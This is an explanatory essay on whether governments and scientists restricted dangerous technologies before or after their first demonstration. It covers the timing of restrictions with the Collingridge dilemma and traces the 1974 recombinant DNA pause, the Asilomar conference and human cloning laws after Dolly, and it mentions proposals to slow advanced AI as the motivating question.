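# Did societies restrict dangerous technologies before or after their first demonstration?

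## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as a restriction

Over the past half-century, governments and scientists have restricted several technologies that they thought dangerous, including recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms), human cloning, heritable genome editing, blinding laser weapons, experiments that make viruses more transmissible, and supersonic airliners. Some of these restrictions were voluntary pauses of a few months and others were treaties, and they came at different stages of the technologies' development. People who argue about new inventions cite these restrictions as evidence either that societies act in time or that they act only after someone has shown that the danger is real.

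Human cloning can be classed as restricted either before or after its first demonstration. Ten days after a Scottish team announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, which was still some way from being possible, according to Herzog and Parson (2016) in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. Laws in several countries followed, also before anyone had cloned a person. These restrictions came late if Dolly counts as the demonstration, but early if only a cloned human does.

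The timing matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one objection to proposals to slow or halt the most advanced systems is that no government will act until something visible has happened. If societies restricted past technologies as soon as there was a sign that the feared thing was within reach, a similar sign might be enough for AI. If they waited for injuries, restraint would come only after damage that could be very large. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that the record is worth studying because people underestimate how often states and inventors have held back.

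### Four stages of a technology

A proxy demonstration is a result that shows a capability is within reach without being the feared thing itself, such as a cloned sheep or a weapon prototype. A full demonstration is the first occurrence of the feared thing, such as the birth of a child with an edited genome. Routine use is the stage at which companies sell the technology, armies field it or operators run it regularly. First harm is the first injury or damage that people generally attribute to the technology.

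The order of first demonstration, first harm and first commercial use can vary. A test pilot may die in a prototype years before any airline buys the aircraft, and a weapon's first attack can be both its full demonstration and its first harm. Proxy demonstrations also tend to come in series, each a little closer to what people fear, so an analyst has to say which one counts and why.

First harm is the hardest stage to date, because people can attribute a harm to a technology only once they recognise it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives several examples from pollution. Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, and in the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, then common industrial chemicals, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Cars and chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide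 use by the time of these discoveries. Regulators could respond only after the harm was discovered, which can be long after it began.

### Forms of restriction

A restriction is any rule or agreed practice that stops or limits an activity. This is narrower than what Maas calls restraint, a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Maas's list of historical cases is broader still and includes delays of every kind. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and cost. Without a rule or an agreement, such cases have no restriction date to compare with the date of a first demonstration.

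The World Health Organization's governance framework *Human genome editing* (2021) describes more than a dozen ways to steer a technology, including patent licences and journal policies. Most of what people mean by restricting a technology takes one of five forms.

| Form | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Researchers or firms, on themselves | Those who join | Persuasion and reputation |
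| Funding condition | A government or another funder | Recipients of the money | Loss of the money |
| Professional norm | Scientific and medical societies | Members, and others who want their respect | Disgrace among colleagues |
| National law | A legislature, or a ministry or regulator under its authority | Everyone in the country | Fines, prison, loss of a licence |
| Treaty | States, by agreement | States that ratify it | National laws, diplomatic pressure, sometimes inspection |

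The table runs roughly from weak to strong, but a restriction's form does not reliably predict its effect. Since the mid-1990s, the US Congress has attached a clause to the health department's annual budget that denies federal money to research in which a human embryo is destroyed. Herzog and Parson point out that embryonic stem cell research continued throughout with state and private money. Another budget clause blocks private work as well. It forbids the US Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing applications for trials of heritable genome editing. No such trial can lawfully begin without the agency's permission, so WHO regards the clause as making the procedure illegal in effect.

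Professional norms are easier to revise than statutes, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but the people who draft them may want to do the research themselves. Norms can also become legal rules over time. Guidelines on stem-cell research from the US National Academies strongly influenced the legal conditions the government later set for funding it, so the same restriction may have one date as a norm and a later one as a rule.

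Laws and decrees sometimes restrict a technology that their drafters did not have in mind. Algeria limits assisted reproduction to married couples who cannot conceive naturally and prohibits collecting embryos for research, and WHO reads these rules as apparently ruling out the birth of gene-edited children. When the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov spoke in 2019 of editing embryos for implantation, Russia's health ministry cited a 2012 decree on assisted reproduction and said it would not approve the plan. The Russian restriction could be dated to either year, but the earlier date is weak evidence of foresight.

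### Moratoria

A moratorium suspends an activity until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Researchers can adopt one themselves, or a government can impose one on them. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria on matters ranging from Antarctic territory to whaling and cloning. They place moratoria between consent and prohibition, because the activity may afterwards resume freely, resume under controls, or stop for good.

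The designers of a moratorium must decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and whether a date, an outside event or a vote will end it. WHO recommends stating either an expiry date or the milestones for lifting the moratorium, since otherwise it may be unclear who has the authority to lift it.

A short suspension can still lead to restrictions after it formally ends. In 1974 the US Congress put a four-month moratorium on federal funding for research on living embryos and fetuses, pending advice from a national commission. Officials issued regulations and lifted the moratorium in 1975, but the regulations required an ethics board to review proposals, and nobody renewed the board's charter and budget when they ran out in 1980. This froze funding in practice until 1985, when Congress replaced the freeze with a prohibition. A list of laws and dates would wrongly show funding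 as open from 1980 to 1985.

### Research, development and use

Research is finding out whether and how something can work, development is turning the result into something usable, and use is applying it for its purpose. A ban on one of these can leave the others legal. WHO therefore asks separately about three kinds of germline editing (changes to eggs, sperm or embryos): laboratory work not intended to lead to a pregnancy, research that transfers an edited embryo to a womb, and treatment outside research. A country might permit the laboratory work and forbid the other two.

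Restrictions on chemical weapons widened in a similar way. Earlier law had prohibited their use in war. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned their production, possession and transfer and, as an essay from the Hoover Institution recounts, gave an international organisation intrusive powers of verification. The date when states "banned" chemical weapons therefore depends on which of these activities is meant.

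The boundaries are often hard to draw. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate to offset warming. All of them covered large-scale deployment, and the strictest also ruled out even the smallest field experiments. Some distinguished research from deployment by the size of the intervention, and others by the purpose of the work. Those that relied on purpose gave little guidance on how an official could establish what a scientist intended.

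Research is also easier to stop than a product on the market. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to public funding, which lets governments review proposals and attach conditions, and to the small, close-knit groups of scientists involved. A pause on laboratory work within months of an alarming result is therefore weak evidence that a government could have withdrawn a popular product as quickly.

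### Measuring the lag

The lag is the date of a named restriction minus the date of a named demonstration, so it is negative when the restriction came first.

Take an invented case. In 2001 researchers erase a chosen memory in a rat. In 2006 a doctor does the same for a human volunteer, in 2010 clinics begin to sell the treatment, and in 2012 a patient loses far more than the memory she wanted gone. Meanwhile neuroscientists agree in 2002 to pause work on human trials, one country outlaws the treatment in 2004, and a group of states signs a treaty against it in 2011. The lags, in years, are these:

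| Demonstration or event | Voluntary pause (2002) | National law (2004) | Treaty (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy demonstration: rat (2001) | +1 | +3 | +10 |
| Full demonstration: volunteer (2006) | −4 | −2 | +5 |
| Routine use: clinics (2010) | −8 | −6 | +1 |
| First harm: patient (2012) | −10 | −8 | −1 |

The national law came three years after the demonstration if the rat counts as the first one, but two years before it if only the volunteer counts. The treaty was signed after clinics had opened but before the first injury. If it took effect only in 2013, counting from that date instead of the signing puts it one year after the injury.

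If nobody has yet done the feared thing, the lag from full demonstration cannot be calculated, and we can say only that restriction has come first so far. We also cannot tell from the dates alone whether the restriction prevented the demonstration, because the thing may have been too difficult or nobody may have wanted it enough.

In writing on weapons law, "ex ante regulation" means legal control of something that does not yet exist or is not yet in wide use. Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of armed conflict, reserves "ex ante" for rules that precede any use in battle in the outline of a seminar at Oxford University. Renic has separate terms for rules made while a weapon is new and in limited use and for rules made after wide and sustained use. A ban on a weapon that one army had used once in battle would be ex ante under the broader definition but not under Renic's. A voluntary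 pause, however early, is not ex ante regulation under either definition, because it has no legal force.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument about when to control a technology comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge held that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects are or will be and can still change the technology. These conditions are seldom met at the same time, because the effects are unknown while the technology is easy to change, and change has become slow and expensive by the time they are known. People still quote the book's line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," as Technology Liberation Front does in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

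*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or the way people used it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Once those problems were obvious, too much else depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then the technology also has political constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

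Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed by keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including this advice. Croy doubts that the advice is usable. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. Croy argues that if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge maintained, the developer has no basis for deciding how much to spend either.

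Another objection is that the words "early" and "late" are vague. Croy asks whether the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the relevant sense, since people could forecast its consequences much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, and finds no guidance in Collingridge. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also remark that Collingridge is not very specific about either word. The four stages make them somewhat more definite. At a proxy demonstration, people learn that a technology is possible, but few have invested money in it or formed habits around it. By the time of routine use, many people have done so, and they know far more about its effects.

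Since 1980, technologies have also proved easier to control than the starkest version of the dilemma suggests. New machines often do harm through pollutants or energy use that regulators already understand, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* places most of the large successes in environmental regulation in this category. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse in advance, but their operators are relatively few and technically competent, so it is practical to build in several layers of protection. The article offers less hope for controlling broad, loosely defined technologies, among which it lists cloning, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Each of these names covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers may also avoid the rule by slightly changing their methods, as they did with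 clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

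## Recombinant DNA was paused after the first experiments and before any harm

Early work on joining DNA from different organisms relied on plasmids, small rings of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome and copies as it multiplies. A researcher cuts open a plasmid with an enzyme, cuts some foreign DNA with the same enzyme, and mixes the two. The enzyme leaves loose ends that stick to each other, and a second enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the enlarged ring into a bacterium, which copies it, including the foreign DNA. The technique gets around the natural barriers that normally keep unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, as Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist and one of its inventors, explained in *The Manipulation of Genes*.

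The bacterium in these experiments was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer, or that a strain with new antibiotic resistance might pass it on to dangerous bacteria. They also worried that a random DNA fragment from a healthy animal might contain a dormant tumour-virus gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that two researchers at the US National Cancer Institute had proposed in 1969 that all vertebrates might carry such genes.

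### Berg's own restraint

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Her project was to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli* to study what each gene did. The following summer she described the plan at a course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to say he wanted the experiment stopped immediately. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Pollack as saying it would be "a real disaster" if one of the viruses then in use turned out to cause cancer in humans.

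Berg at first saw no real danger, and his laboratory went on joining DNA. In October 1971 his colleague David Jackson linked SV40 to a bacterial plasmid, making the first molecule with DNA from two unrelated species. That winter Berg suspended the next step, putting the hybrid into living cells, and early in 1972 he assured Pollack that his group would not grow SV40 genes in *E. coli*. He could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The library also states that Berg had never planned to put his hybrids into bacteria, but Yi's account, which draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz, leaves little doubt that her project was meant to do this.

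Jackson, Robert Symons and Berg published their laborious method in 1972, and Mertz soon found a much easier one. She and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, showed that a single enzyme, EcoRI, leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts. By June 1972 she had used it to make SV40 hybrids efficiently. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilised them instead. Mertz might have been the first person to clone a gene, and Yi argues that the restraint of Mertz's laboratory allowed others to do it first.

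Berg therefore stopped after making the molecule needed for the experiment that worried Pollack, but before doing the experiment itself. His decision applied only to his own laboratory. In January 1973 he helped convene nearly a hundred scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of working with tumour viruses. Opinions on acceptable risk differed widely. Francis Black of Yale said that losing five or ten lives might be a small loss compared with the number that cancer research would save. Around the same time Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had antibodies, which meant they had already been exposed to the virus, although none had fallen ill.

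### The method works

In March 1973 Cohen and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), joined two plasmids with different antibiotic-resistance genes and grew the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, before their paper appeared in November. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the academy's president that certain hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary.

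By October 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, without telling Berg beforehand. Morrow chose a frog gene partly because it seemed unlikely to raise safety objections. The bacteria copied the frog DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in making a protein. This suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture animal proteins such as insulin, but also that they might carry harmful genes just as readily.

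People kept phoning Berg to ask for materials. Some planned "some kind of horror experiment", he recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), and when he questioned them, they had not considered the risks at all. The new method, in Berg's words, "made it possible for anybody to do anything", whereas in 1971 one laboratory's decision had been enough to prevent the SV40 experiment because few others could have done it.

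The academy asked Berg for advice, and on 17 April 1974 he met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They discussed Morrow's result, among other things, and Yi regards that result as the catalyst for the general pause.

### The letter of July 1974

*Science* published the group's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), on 26 July, and it also appeared in *Nature* and the academy's *Proceedings*. Berg and ten others signed it, including Cohen, Boyer, David Baltimore and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

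- making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those strains did not already have, or that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The signatories asked scientists to weigh plans for joining animal DNA to plasmids carefully, but did not ask them to stop. Much of recombinant DNA research remained open, although later accounts often describe a moratorium on the whole field. The signatories wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also requested an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded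 that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

The appeal came sixteen months after Cohen and Boyer's success and thirteen months after Boyer announced it. Most of the scientists involved feared a microbe carrying cancer genes or dangerous new resistance, so for them the 1973 experiment was a proxy rather than a full demonstration. People who objected to any mixing of distant species could call Morrow's frog experiment the full demonstration, which would make the lag nine months. The distinction is least clear for antibiotic resistance, because shortly before the letter Cohen and his technician Annie Chang had moved a resistance plasmid from *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, into *E. coli*. This was close to the first type of experiment on the list.

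Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and most later histories agree. Herzog and Parson also report that every researcher complied, but they cite Berg's own recollections, so the claim rests largely on the word of the organisers. It is still plausible, because the field was small, the deferral was short and the signatories included the field's leading figures. Signatories also put off some of their own work. Baltimore, for example, put aside polio research that would have used the new technique.

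The pause did not cover commercial activity, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew of the plan and feared that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety.

### Asilomar and the levels of containment

About 150 people returned to Asilomar in late February 1975, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and sixteen journalists. For much of the conference they could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg later said had "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked through the night on a proposal to replace the pause with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. Nearly everyone accepted it the next morning. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for an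 AI-safety institute, Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that researchers should still postpone.

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
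| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes, or from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Genes from animal viruses, or uncharacterised DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |
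| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes, and cultures above ten litres that could make harmful products | None judged adequate |

The letter had put off all work with animal viruses, but the conference allowed it in *E. coli* if the bacteria were too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers considered such biological barriers the most important safeguard, because air locks and careful laboratory practice could reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it. Suitable strains did not yet exist, although several groups were trying to breed them. The conference had narrowed the ban, but some of the newly permitted work could not begin until those strains were available.

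### From voluntary rules to conditions of funding

NIH immediately adopted the Asilomar scheme as interim rules, then issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice at P1 to the air locks and showers used for the deadliest germs at P4. Three biological levels specified how weak the bacteria had to be. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely colonises the human bowel. EK2 was a strain altered so that only about one cell in a hundred million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

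The guidelines were conditions of funding. Herzog and Parson report that NIH decided against binding regulations because it wanted to act before support for the voluntary rules faded and to be able to revise the guidelines easily. The other federal research agencies adopted the guidelines, as did most private biotechnology firms, which hoped to avoid stricter laws.

Researchers complied less fully with the NIH rules than they had with the pause. Early in 1977 a researcher at UCSF who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for some weeks before destroying them. Several groups were by then competing to produce insulin, a valuable drug, and an observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know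 the NIH rules". Yi describes how Boyer's new company, Genentech, lawfully avoided the strictest requirements by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up recombinant DNA research on the day the NIH guidelines came out. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and some of its own biologists had objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing adversary of the university, held hearings and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The council then imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than a hundred hours of testimony. On its advice, the council passed an ordinance in 1977 that banned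 P4 work and made the NIH guidelines compulsory, with some additions. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade research that NIH allowed.

Members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. One of them, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists. None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and the feared accidents had not happened. In an unpublished sequel to his 1974 letter, drafted in February 1978, Berg noted that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so *E. coli* was unlikely to read most of these genes correctly.

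NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and by January 1980 had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Institutions with NIH money must still follow the guidelines, which now place few constraints on ordinary work. Local rules lasted longer, and ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own by 2024. Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to welcome these rules. Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring towns might still refuse permission.

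### Too narrow, or needless?

Critics have objected for fifty years to how the scientists defined the problem. Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a left-wing group to which Signer belonged, wrote to the participants that such decisions required public participation. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists from the podium that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" and that they were not competent to make it alone.

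Many of these critics suspect that scientists kept the discussion technical to keep legislators out, and there is some evidence for this. Herzog and Parson accept that researchers had an interest in preventing clumsier rules from outside, but also see genuine caution under uncertainty. Watson recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that "we wanted to seem like good guys". Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberate because time was short, applications to people were speculative and far off, and safety was urgent. This reasonably answers the complaint about eugenics, but not Capron's objection about the immediate risk of experiments to people who had no say in them. He seems to have been right that others could judge that risk, since the Cambridge board, a panel of ordinary residents, studied it for months and ended up close to the NIH position.

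Watson later made the opposite complaint, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and comparing it to the fallout shelters of the early 1960s. He said he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), a history of the European side of the affair, reports that from 1975 he campaigned against any legislation on recombinant DNA. He was right that the danger was small. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Most of those experiments came after NIH relaxed its rules, so strict containment cannot be the main reason for the good record.

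But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and the voluntary pause lasted only about seven months, although the experiments judged most dangerous at Asilomar had to wait longer. Watson's better argument is that scientists brought the political trouble on themselves, since press reports from Asilomar made recombinant DNA a national issue. Berg sometimes seemed to have doubts too. Asked on television in 1977 whether he would do the same again, he said that he did not know, but that it had been right at the time. Baltimore has been firmer, saying that things "would have been a lot worse" if they had not acted. He may be right, because reporters could have learned of the worries anyway, and scientists who had kept quiet about them would have been poorly placed to argue against Kennedy's bill.

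Judgements at the fiftieth anniversary were mostly favourable, with reservations. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the outcome a remarkable success but grant that the fears were greatly overstated and that people still dispute who should have taken part. Yi praises the intention but faults the moratorium for ignoring the patents and companies that were already changing the field. Some of the precautions were worthwhile regardless of recombinant DNA. Grace reports that Berg later counted better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results, and the fact that his staff had antibodies to SV40 supports his view. Many of the biochemists then moving into virus research had no training in handling germs, and some still pipetted samples by mouth.

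## Human cloning was banned after a sheep and before a human

Cloning an animal means producing another with the same genes in its cell nuclei. Biologists had cloned frogs well before Dolly the sheep, but many thought it impossible to make a new mammal from an adult's cell, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Born This Week*. A skin cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but use different ones, and nobody knew whether a specialised mammalian cell could lose its specialisation and give rise to a whole animal. In February 1997, Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues reported in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that a cell from a sheep's udder had done so.

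Their method is called somatic cell nuclear transfer, because it puts the nucleus of a body (somatic) cell into an egg that has lost its own. Wilmut and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They took udder cells from a six-year-old pregnant ewe and grew them in dishes.
2. For five days they starved the cells of serum, which made them stop dividing. The team thought that a resting cell's genes would be easier to reset.
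3. They collected unfertilised eggs from ewes of another breed and removed the nuclei.
4. They applied electric pulses to each emptied egg and an udder cell. The pulses fused the two and started the egg developing, as a sperm normally would.
5. They kept the embryos in the tied-off oviducts of sheep for six days, then moved the survivors to the wombs of other ewes.

The team made 277 fused eggs, of which 29 developed far enough to transfer into thirteen ewes. One ewe became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996. The success rate was about 0.4% per fused egg, or 3.4% per transferred embryo. Oxford University Press's *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning* mistakenly describes all 277 as implanted, which makes the last stage look almost ten times less efficient than it was. The team also cloned lambs from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three cell types, the ewes lost 62% of their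 fetuses, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating.

If a cloned human embryo survives for five or six days, a laboratory can transfer it to a womb in the hope of a birth (reproductive cloning) or take it apart to grow embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue (therapeutic cloning). The laboratory work before that is the same, so progress towards one is also progress towards the other. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020) explains in *Human reproductive cloning* that researchers wanted these stem cells because a patient's immune system should not reject tissue grown from the patient's own clone. People who give an embryo the moral standing of a person often think therapeutic cloning is worse than reproductive cloning, because it creates an embryo in order to destroy it.

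One lamb was weak evidence that humans could be cloned, and Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* cautioned that the technique might not work in other species. But Dolly removed the main theoretical reason for thinking human cloning impossible. If cell specialisation did not permanently alter a sheep's DNA, it probably did not alter a human's either, and practice might improve the success rate. Within two weeks, Herzog and Parson note, researchers in Oregon announced cloned monkeys, although these came from embryonic cells, not from an adult. Public discussion turned at once to what Greely describes as "cloned designer babies and armies of cloned warrior slaves".

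### Two laws from 1990

Germany and Britain had both legislated against human cloning more than six years before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in December 1990, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for artificially causing a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person. The offence depends on the result rather than the method, so it seems to cover the technique used to make Dolly. German lawyers have still argued over whether a clone's genetic information counts as "the same", because a clone gets a little DNA from the egg's mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and so is not quite identical to the person cloned.

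Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* was tied more closely to a method. It required a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo, and no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with one from elsewhere. Parliament intended this clause to outlaw human cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*. Dolly's makers instead replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The Act also defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and the egg that became Dolly was never fertilised. On a literal reading, the Act neither prohibited creating a human embryo cloned this way nor required a licence for it.

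The government held that the Act did cover cloned embryos and that the licensing authority could prevent cloned babies by refusing permission. In January 2001 Parliament finished approving regulations that allowed therapeutic cloning under licence (Klotzko, *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*). Bruno Quintavalle of the ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, argued in court that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act, and on 15 November a High Court judge agreed (*Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, 2001). The ruling left both therapeutic and reproductive cloning legal and unregulated in Britain.

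People feared that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had promised to clone a human, might now come to Britain to do it. spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) was sceptical of the panic, but the government rushed out a bill. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), ministers introduced it in the House of Lords on 21 November, the Commons took it through every stage on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment. Under the Act, which did not mention research, anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation could go to prison for ten years.

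Six weeks later the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The judges held that "where fertilisation is complete" concerned when the law began to protect an embryo, not how it was made. Emily Jackson, a lawyer who sat on the licensing authority, explains in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that Parliament had no intention about embryos made without fertilisation, because in 1990 nobody thought they were possible, and that judges may not guess what it would have wanted. The Lords could say only that Parliament had not meant to distinguish between ways of making embryos.

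Quintavalle also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, it forbade anyone to license them. The Lords rejected this too, so the clause written to outlaw cloning did not outlaw the method that worked. On their reading, however, the Act's general licensing requirement had always applied to cloned embryos. The gap that the emergency Act was meant to close had therefore never existed, though ministers could not have known this in November 2001. Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a broader rule in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, under which a woman may receive only a "permitted embryo", made by fertilising an egg with a sperm.

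### Responses to Dolly

President Clinton's ban on federal money for human cloning did not bind privately funded laboratories, so he asked them to hold off voluntarily. He also gave a new bioethics commission ninety days to report. Herzog and Parson write that the biotechnology industry's association agreed to a pause immediately but urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also stop researchers from copying cells. The commission called reproductive cloning morally unacceptable and recommended a law to suspend it for three to five years. Its members had trouble agreeing on ethics, so they relied heavily on the risk to the child, an argument that would weaken if cloning became safer.

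In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist, announced that he would clone humans before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded that it had authority over human cloning and that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. Senators proposed a stricter bill, S. 1601, which would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by nuclear transfer, even for research. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against the bill, arguing that the FDA and the voluntary pauses gave enough protection, and a filibuster blocked it. The House of Representatives passed similar bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not.

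Congress has therefore never made human cloning a crime. The federal government may not fund it, several states prohibit it, and a clinic that wanted to implant a cloned embryo would need the FDA's permission. As of 2016, nobody had challenged the agency's claim to this authority in court, according to Herzog and Parson. The FDA has used it at least once, to stop work at a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, run by Clonaid. The company was founded by the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believed that aliens had told them to clone people. But the FDA judges safety and effectiveness, so it would have weak grounds to refuse a method that had become safe. Federal law also does not forbid private laboratories from cloning embryos for stem cells.

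European governments agreed on a binding text within a year. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to its Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes, which avoids the German difficulty over mitochondria. Each state may decide what "human being" means, so it can ratify the protocol and still permit therapeutic cloning. The protocol came into force in March 2001, but neither Germany nor Britain has signed it.

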